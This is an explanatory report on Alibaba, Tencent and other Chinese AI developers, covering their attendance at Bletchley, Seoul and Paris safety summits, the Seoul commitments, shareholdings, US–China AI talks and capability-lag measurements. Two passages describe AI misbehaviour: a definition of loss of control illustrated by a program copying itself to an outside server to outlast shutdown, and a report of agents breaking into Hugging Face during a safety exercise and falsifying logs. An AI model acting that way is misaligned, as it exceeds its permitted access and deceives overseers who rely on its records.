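# Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese AI developers: their place at the frontier and their part in Western-led safety forums

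## The companies, the forums and the terms used

Alibaba and Tencent are two of China's largest technology companies, and both develop large AI models. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where ministers, companies and researchers discussed the risks of the most capable AI systems. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, includes forty companies and industry organisations, most of them American or European. Alibaba and Tencent are the only Chinese ones; Baidu, ByteDance and China's AI start-ups are absent. The list also includes China's government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

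That guest list raises three questions: which Chinese developers Western hosts have invited, how strong those developers' models are, and how far the developers follow the safety frameworks that Western governments and companies have settled on. These need separate answers, because an invited company may have a mediocre model, and companies that were not invited have built excellent ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts how DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up absent from Bletchley, released a model called R1 in early 2025 and set off the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, that of the chip designer Nvidia. In July 2026 a model from Moonshot, also absent from Bletchley, triggered a second sell-off in technology shares, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*.

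### The developers

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, divides China's developers into technology giants and start-ups. The distinction matters mainly for funding. Most Chinese developers give away their best models, which makes it hard to earn anything from them, and according to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The giants can cover the shortfall with income from shopping, games or advertising, while the start-ups have to find investors.

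Alibaba, an e-commerce group based in Hangzhou, develops the Qwen models. Developers have downloaded them more than any other family of freely downloadable models in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The company has made its primary goal artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.

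Tencent runs the messaging service Weixin (WeChat abroad) and a large video-game business, and it builds its language models into its own products. The company used to call these models Hunyuan and now calls them Hy, as Tencent (2026) explained when it widened access to its Hy3 model in August. Some news reports still use the old name, so Hy4, which Tencent released in November 2026, also appears as Hunyuan 4.

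ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, which has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, long kept its models closed but later began releasing some of its flagship models for download, according to Stanford HAI.

Among the start-ups, DeepSeek became known for R1, which surprised investors as much by its efficiency as by its ability. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, develops the GLM models. It was the first developer of large AI models anywhere to list on a stock exchange, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. Zhipu also trades as Z.ai, and RTHK (2026) reported in June that it would change its English company name from Knowledge Atlas Technology to Z.AI. Moonshot, in Beijing, develops the Kimi models, and its Kimi K3 was the largest downloadable model in the world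 when it came out. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes models that handle several media besides text, and chatbots that play characters, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. StepFun, also in Shanghai, works on multimodal models under the name Step. Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft, founded 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models.

### Rivals that own shares in one another

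The two groups are less separate than the list suggests, because Alibaba and Tencent have invested in several of the start-ups. In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a voluntary pledge that Britain and South Korea announced at the second summit, in Seoul. Reuters, in a report carried by The Hindu, described Zhipu as backed by Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi. Alibaba and Tencent had not signed the commitments themselves, though this description could suggest that they had.

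How much they own varies a good deal, and published figures need care. For MiniMax, Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* took its numbers from the company's prospectus: before the share sale of January 2026 Alibaba held 13.7% and Tencent 2.6%. On the day of the listing a summary box beside Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) put the stakes at 12.52% and 2.37%. Caixin labels the box as AI-generated, which is a reason for doubt, but the figures hold up to a rough check. MiniMax planned to sell at least 25.4 million shares, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026), and the market value that Caixin Global reports implies about 305 million shares in total. A sale of that size would dilute 13.7% to about 12.6% and 2.6% to about 2.4%. (The sum leaves out whatever Alibaba, which also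 backed the offering, bought in it.)

Yicai Global wrongly calls Alibaba, Tencent and two other investors the "controlling shareholders" of MiniMax. MiniMax's prospectus uses that term only for the founder, Yan Junjie, and the entities through which he holds his shares. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent controls the company, so neither could have signed a safety pledge on its behalf.

Alibaba's largest known holding was in Moonshot. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* records an investment of about US$0.8 billion for roughly 36% of the start-up. Writers still repeat that percentage, but Moonshot has raised money several times since:

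- US$500 million at a valuation of US$4.3 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent both taking part as existing investors, as reported in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*;
- more than US$700 million in February 2026, in a round that Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital led, at a valuation above US$10 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026);
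- about US$2 billion at US$20 billion, under the lead of Meituan's venture arm, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*;
- US$3.5 billion at US$35 billion in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times, whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

These four funding rounds would have diluted Alibaba's 36% stake in Moonshot to about a quarter if it had bought no shares in them. This is only a rough guide, because Alibaba bought shares in at least two of the rounds, which would make its stake larger, and any other rounds would make it smaller. The size of Tencent's stake in Moonshot is unclear.

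Tencent has also bought into DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported in November that Tencent affiliates contributed about 9.6% of the start-up's second funding round, a share that only funds linked to the battery maker CATL matched. The round's investors hold their shares through a vehicle that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's share of the round gives it about 1.7% of the company, on top of whatever it acquired in the first round. Yicai Global does not name Alibaba among the investors.

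These shareholdings have not stopped the companies from competing. Moonshot's Kimi is a direct rival of Alibaba's Qwen, and when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026, it advertised higher scores than those of Moonshot's latest model. A minority shareholder may have some influence over a start-up's safety policy, but the shareholding alone is not evidence that it has used that influence. A start-up's promise also does not cover its investors' models, so Zhipu's signature applies to GLM but not to Alibaba's Qwen or Tencent's Hy.

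### Terms

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Claude Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic, was an example in 2026; 80,000 Hours calls it the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. The frontier moves, so a model can belong to it at release and fall behind within a year. People can disagree about whether Chinese models are near enough to count, as 80,000 Hours places the best of them about six and a half months behind the American ones.

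An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. These are the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, about 2.8 trillion of them, on 27 July 2026, and from that day anyone with enough hardware could run the model without Moonshot's help or knowledge. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for abuse, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies that others have already downloaded, which is why the term often comes up in discussions of safety. Companies often call such releases "open source", though in the strict sense that term means more than publishing the weights. A company may also release the weights of only some of its models. Alibaba, for example, kept the weights of Qwen4-Max to itself and promised smaller versions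 of the series for download.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published document that sets out which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. For instance, a developer might commit to testing every new model for its ability to help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, and to withholding any model that scores above a given level until added safeguards bring the risk down. The developer has to write the framework before it knows the test results, because a threshold chosen afterwards constrains no one. A *system card* reports on a single model, usually at release. Tencent (2026) promised system cards along with the weights of Hy4. Such a card can describe tests and precautions in detail without stating what Tencent would do if a later model did worse.

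A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or could escape human control. For example, testers place a model in an isolated computer network, tell it to find and exploit a weakness, and count how often it succeeds. Developers who take precautions in training still need such a test, because only an evaluation can show whether the precautions worked. Tencent said that it had filtered material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of Hy4's training data, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Filtering may well reduce what a model can do in an attack, but a model that is good at programming in general may recover some of the missing skill.

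*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. For example, a program might copy itself to an outside server while doing an ordinary task, then keep working there after its operators shut down the original. The law firm Freshfields lists the ability to evade human oversight among the severe risks that governments discussed in Seoul, alongside helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons. The second risk is a form of misuse, in which a person intends the harm and controls the system, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank. Reports sometimes confuse the two. The Reuters story in The Standard, for instance, presents limits on models' hacking skills as a way to prevent loss of control. Such limits may help against both risks, since a system needs some of the same skills to break out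 of its confines, but a developer that guards well against misuse may still guard poorly against loss of control.

### What "Western-led" covers

The forums include government summits, industry bodies and company pledges. Britain began the summits at Bletchley, and they continued in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading American developers set up and that was itself invited to Bletchley. Among the pledges, the Seoul commitments are the most important for the Chinese developers.

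"Western-led" is a loose label that describes who convened the forums better than who took part. South Korea co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul. Japan and Singapore joined the leaders' declaration there (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the commitments alongside the American ones. China's government co-signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but did not join the leaders' declaration or the ministerial statement in Seoul.

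### Attending, signing and complying

Three claims about a company each need their own evidence: that it attended a forum, that it signed something, and that it complies with what it signed. Writers on Chinese participation often treat them as one.

Attending a summit means only being present at it. The British government's Bletchley list, last updated on the eve of the summit, shows that Alibaba and Tencent had confirmed they would attend, but it is not evidence that they promised anything. The Bletchley Declaration was an agreement between governments, so the Chinese state signed it, and Alibaba and Tencent are not parties to it.

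A company signs a text by putting its name to it, and it need not attend a summit to do so. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, months after the Seoul summit and a few days before the one in Paris. MLex identified MiniMax and 01.AI among them, which brought the number of Chinese signatories to three. Alibaba and Tencent, the two Chinese companies at Bletchley, were not among the three.

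A company complies with the Seoul commitments if it does what the text requires, and the text is fairly specific. *New voluntary commitments* reproduces the wording, under which signatories agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. They must also define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and must not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below that point. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. It is much harder to verify that a company holds back dangerous models, since the occasion may never arise, or the company may tell no one when it does. The pledge is voluntary, and a signatory that misses the deadline faces embarrassment at most.

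A company can also do part of what a pledge requires without having signed it. Tencent, for example, has filtered Hy4's training data and promised system cards. These steps are evidence about Tencent's conduct whether or not it has signed.

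## Attendance and signatures at Western-led safety forums

Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit but have not signed the Seoul commitments. The three Chinese companies that signed, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were not on the Bletchley guest list.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Before the summit, a member of Parliament asked whether the British government had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, or any firm that BGI owned or had invested in. The science department replied that it would limit the summit to around 100 participants, including world leaders and leading frontier AI companies, and that it had considered national security in choosing them (Parallel Parliament, 2023). It did not say whether it had invited BGI, which does not appear on the UK government's final list of roughly 120 governments and organisations. The question suggests that the choice of Chinese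 guests was already sensitive.

Half of the forty industry organisations on the AI Safety Summit attendee list had their headquarters in the United States, according to *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* by UKTN, a British technology news site. UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the forty, of which 18 were large, established firms and 16 were start-ups and scale-ups, mostly older and bigger ones. Only five companies were from East Asia: Alibaba and Tencent from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Sony from Japan.

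A preference for established companies may partly explain why China's start-ups were missing. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the list included Mistral, a French company founded only that year, but not Baidu or ByteDance. The list does not include reasons for absences, and a missing company may have declined an invitation.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* confirms that representatives of Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit, along with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse. China's government sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening plenary. He called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a greater say. He also cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's positions that Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier. China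 then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, told Elon Musk in an interview that he was pleased with China's participation.

At Bletchley, some companies promised to give deeper access to their future models before releasing them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, eight of these companies also signed the Seoul commitments six months later. The article calls the earlier group Western-centric. It also treats the promise as part of the Bletchley Declaration, but only governments signed the Declaration. Alibaba and Tencent cannot be among the eight, because neither signed in Seoul. They attended the Bletchley discussions, while several American companies also took on a loose obligation.

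### Seoul, May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on the first day of the summit, 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them:

- nine from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI);
- two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics);
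- two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute);
- one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu).

Fourteen of the sixteen signatories had been on the Bletchley guest list. The two newcomers were G42 and Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory. Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit but did not sign the pledge. Aleph Alpha, Databricks, Hugging Face and Stability AI, which also worked on AI models, did the same.

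The press release lists the companies that agreed, but not any others the hosts had asked. Alibaba and Tencent may have refused, wanted more time, or never received a request. These possibilities have quite different implications for the companies' attitude to safety, and the list of signatories doesn't show which is true.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, wrote in a statement for the release that developers must prioritize safety measures that align AI systems with human values. He did not mention risk thresholds or a date for Zhipu's own framework. Three other Chinese figures, none from a company that develops large models, welcomed the commitments in the same document: Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Center for Long-term AI, and Brian Tse. Zeng, whose comment was the most specific, wanted companies and countries to use compatible risk thresholds, so that a system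 judged too dangerous in one place does not pass as safe in another.

The British government described the sixteen signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world and pointed to the presence of both China and the United States. This overstated China's representation. Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory, ranked third in market share among companies that sell language models to Chinese businesses, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Carnegie called the other Chinese companies "conspicuously absent" and saw their absence as a substantial limitation of the pledge.

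Zhipu signed in Seoul even though China did not join the ministerial statement there. At Bletchley, the Chinese government had signed but the Chinese companies had not. The government's conduct at a summit is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese companies do there.

### The additions of February 2025

On 7 February 2025 the British government updated a web page to add four companies to the list: MiniMax, 01.AI, the chip designer Nvidia and Magic, a small Californian developer. MLex noticed the change and asked the technology ministry for comment, but received none. The list now had three Chinese signatories out of twenty, up from one out of sixteen.

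MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February, which was the deadline for signatories to publish their safety frameworks. Either they had frameworks nearly ready or they expected nobody to hold them to the deadline. Neither had published one when METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, compiled the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

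Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories. The UK government says it last updated the list on 7 February 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted sixteen original signatories and four later ones that December. Because all twenty names are known, this is one of the few points in the record where absence is firmly established.

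On the day that MiniMax and 01.AI joined, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also launched a tool for developers to report their safety work under a code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed. MLex names OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google, all American, among the tool's supporters.

### Paris, February 2025, and the launch of CnAISDA

China sent a more senior delegation to the third summit, which France and India co-hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, attended as Xi Jinping's special representative. China signed the final statement along with around sixty others, including the European Union, India and Japan, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement was mainly about developing AI and spreading its benefits, with safety and trust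 as conditions, and Concordia AI judged that the summit had failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those agreed at Bletchley and Seoul. China's signature in Paris is therefore weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than its signature at Bletchley.

The most important Chinese contribution came at a side event, where a group of institutions announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up since Bletchley. The name in Chinese translates more closely as a research network for AI development and safety, and "network" describes it well. Concordia AI names eight founding members:

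| Type of institution | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Tsinghua University |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Think tanks under the government | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), China Center for Information Industry Development |

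None of the eight is a commercial developer. Alibaba, Tencent and the start-ups have at most an indirect link through CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT works closely with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, endorsed the alliance's own voluntary safety commitments.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, including those with foreign safety institutes, and advises the Chinese government, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (*How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, 2025). Its role differs from that of Western counterparts such as Britain's institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In June 2025 Singer, Elmgren and Guest found no sign that CnAISDA was set up to test frontier models independently, so a Chinese company that wanted an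 outside check on a new model would have had to go elsewhere, such as to one of CnAISDA's member institutions.

Singer and colleagues explain that the network form had a political advantage. Several Chinese institutions could have claimed to be the national safety institute, and a coalition spared the government from choosing one. But this form also left CnAISDA's authority somewhat vague. Its leaders say they have the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear. Concordia AI had noted after the launch that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed CnAISDA, though state media covered it extensively.

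Its influence comes largely from three people. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues think this group is sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but the government probably backs it mainly to gain a part in global discussions. They also expected cooperation with the United States to be difficult, because the future of the American institute was uncertain and the Trump administration cared more about AI's opportunities than its dangers.

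### Scientists, industry bodies and Chinese-led venues

Chinese scientists have taken part in Western discussions of AI risk more steadily than Chinese companies have. Shortly before Bletchley, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened a meeting at Ditchley Park in England with the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The participants called on governments to make developers register models above a certain capability level and submit to outside audits, according to Concordia AI. They also asked governments and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. Yao, Zhang and Xue then co-wrote an article with 21 others that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems.

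Yao and Xue both spoke at the launch of CnAISDA in Paris, and Zhang had welcomed the Seoul commitments. The same few academics connect most of these events, while the companies taking part vary. The academics asked for more than any Chinese developer has promised under the Seoul commitments or at home, and a professor at Tsinghua has no say over whether Alibaba releases a model, so their statements should not be taken as the position of Alibaba or Tencent.

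Leading American companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In late 2023 Concordia AI wrote that these companies had made specific promises about testing and watermarks, while Chinese developers preferred general statements on ethics. It suggested that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance could become the place where Chinese companies agreed on common standards. The commitments of December 2024 bore this out, as Chinese developers, including Zhipu and the two companies that would join the Seoul commitments in February 2025, signed up to a domestic scheme instead of, or in addition to, the American one.

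China's government has preferred the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussions there on a new international institution for AI, and both Wu at Bletchley and Zhang Guoqing in Paris referred to the initiative in their speeches. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven most senior officials in China, made the same case at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He warned against disorderly competition in AI and compared safety to a car's brakes, saying a driver cannot confidently accelerate on a motorway without them. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as evidence that China is also willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN.

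The main Chinese-led gathering is the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai in July. Singer and colleagues proposed using the 2025 conference to test CnAISDA's influence within China, by looking at how seriously the country's top leaders dealt with frontier risks there and whether concrete commitments followed. The test is also sensible for the Western summits, because a government that speaks about catastrophic risk only abroad may be doing so mainly for its foreign audience.

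### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have also discussed AI directly. Their first official round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two governments then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years.

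Trump and Xi agreed to open a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September, on the margins of trade consultations. The Chinese side described the exchange as candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a more definite plan. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry also announced a next round in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. "Super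 intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He also said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the talks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release would affect developers most directly. If the two governments compared their methods, a company such as Alibaba might one day face similar tests in both countries, though nobody has announced such a scheme.

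The presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is less clear whether officials also held the separate exchange planned for that month. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The one specific result concerned the military. Bessent said both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither WGCU nor AsiaOne mentions a separate session on AI. The summit may have replaced it,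 or officials may have met without publicity.

Even the promise of guardrails was a change for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add any for fear of losing the American lead. The rivalry had not eased by the week of the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips and Bessent called American technological superiority the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

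No Chinese AI developer appears as a participant in these accounts, and the dialogue as announced does not include companies. The closest a company came to involvement was when Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits. He represented a chip supplier, and his attendance did not make him a party to the AI talks.

Companies would still matter to the incident channel because they would usually be the first to know of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one informs the other, and they would probably need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety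 institutes. CnAISDA would be an obvious candidate on the Chinese side, but it is a loose network of universities and laboratories, which is not well suited to responding to emergencies.

Triolo's example of an incident worth reporting is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country. This had already happened between companies in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and then falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the bar at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thinks that anything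 affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both presidents quickly. A Chinese developer's duties under the channel would depend on how the governments settled these questions, and they had not made any decisions public by the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

### Reading the attendance record

The table covers the first three summits, the later additions to the Seoul commitments and the bilateral talks of 2026.

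| Event | Date | Chinese firms named as present | Chinese firms signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent | None; governments signed the Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | None named | Zhipu |
| Additions to the Seoul commitments | 7 February 2025 | No meeting | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | None named | None named; China's government signed the final statement |
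| US–China talks on AI | May, September and November 2026 | None named | None; the talks were between governments |

The attendance list is good evidence that Britain, after considering national security, was willing to host Alibaba and Tencent in 2023, and that the two companies were willing to come. It is much weaker evidence about the companies that are missing. It does not show whether Baidu turned down an invitation or never had one, and DeepSeek's later views on safety cannot be inferred from its absence, since it was then a very young company.

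Attending a forum can have effects that a list of signatures doesn't show. Singer and colleagues argue that inviting prominent Chinese figures to Bletchley and elsewhere helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China, and that CnAISDA grew out of this. Their argument concerns scientists and former officials, who returned home and built an institution. There is no comparable account of what the representatives of Alibaba or Tencent did with what they heard at Bletchley.

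So far, whether a Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments has not indicated whether it publishes its safety plans. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy. All twelve had signed the commitments, and none was Chinese. Five of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories had also published nothing that METR counted. One was Inflection AI, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in Seoul that he looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France.

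## Measurements of where Chinese models stand

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen was near the front of the Chinese group. Tencent's Hy was well behind it in the spring, and the evidence that it has since caught up comes mostly from Tencent.

### Scores on a shared index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into a single Intelligence Index. It revises the index often, and only scores from the same version are comparable. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, for example, scored 56.6 on 7 June, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). By August the index had become harder, which lowered the scores of unchanged models. Qwen3.7 Max fell to 46, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*.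 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61.4 to about 56.

The table compares Chinese models with the best American model at the time. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), except the score for Tencent's Hy3 preview, which comes from Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)*. The June scores come from MEO Advisors. The August scores come from The Decoder for the Chinese models and Artificial Analysis (2026) for the American one. The American score came after a small revision that moved most models by less than a point. MiMo is the model family of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars.

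| Date (2026) | Best US model | Alibaba or Tencent | Other Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | GPT-5.5: 60 | Hy3 preview: 42 | Kimi K2.6: 54; MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 52 |
| 7 June | Claude Opus 4.8: 61.4 | Qwen3.7 Max: 56.6 | MiniMax M3: 54.7; MiMo V2.5 Pro: 53.8; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 51.5 |
| Early August | Claude Opus 5: 63 | Qwen3.8 Max: 56 | Kimi K3: 57; GLM-5.2: 51 |

The distance between the best American and the best Chinese model hardly changed over these months, at five or six points. Alibaba had the top Chinese model in June and was one point behind Moonshot in August. (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives Qwen3.8 Max 58 points instead of 56, but also places it behind Kimi K3.)

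Tencent's Hy3 preview scored 12 points below Kimi K2.6 and 18 below GPT-5.5, assuming all three scores come from the same version of the index, as their dates suggest. The finished Hy3 followed in July. *Hy3-FP8*, a page by Doubleword, which hosted the model, lists it at 25.3. That is lower than the preview's score, but it comes from version 4.3 of the index, so it does not mean the model got worse.

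By November Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5, which has nine tests. Raschka explains that they cover knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, with each area counting for a quarter of the total. Several tests require a model to work as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps with tools such as a computer terminal. The September update of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 34 on this version, below the median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. Newer competitors and the change of tests may both have contributed to the low score.

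Alibaba has since replaced that model with Qwen4-Max, which it opened in preview on 11 November and released in its final version five days later, according to Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026). Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max scores near the top of coding benchmarks and beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, The Straits Times reported. Tencent says that Hy4 ranks among the world's leading open-source models. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* reports that an early version won 51.2% of comparisons with Kimi K3 and lost 40.9%, with an average mark of 2.99 against Kimi K3's 2.94. Both companies ran or chose these tests themselves. Even if Tencent's result is right, it puts the preview roughly level with Kimi K3, the best Chinese model of July, which was still some way behind the American ones.

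### Calculating a capability lag

Index points are hard to interpret on their own, so researchers often convert them into a capability lag, the time between a leading US model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. They usually use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

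For example, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, which has an ECI of 156.42, on 2 August 2026. The earliest US model with at least that score was GPT-5.4, which reached 156.49 on 5 March. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored slightly too low, at 156.22. The lag is therefore 150 days, or 4.9 months.

A second method converts the score gap into time. The best US model on 2 August was Claude Fable 5, with 162.48, so Alibaba was 6.06 points behind. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the gap equals about 5.2 months of progress (6.06 ÷ 14 × 12).

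The two results agree well here, but both are less precise than they look. If GPT-5.3 Codex had scored a quarter of a point more, the first method would have given a lag of 5.9 months. Epoch AI also gives a 90% confidence interval for each score, and the one for Qwen 3.8 Max runs from 154.56 to 158.28. At the lower end, the matching US model would be GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the lag would be 7.7 months.

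The next table applies the first method to one recent model from each of five Chinese developers, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Those scores include no Tencent model.

| Model and developer | Release (2026) | ECI | First US model to reach that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Alibaba | 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |
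| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 |
| GLM-5.2, Zhipu | 16 June | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |
| MiniMax-M3, MiniMax | 1 June | 147.8 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 9.8 |

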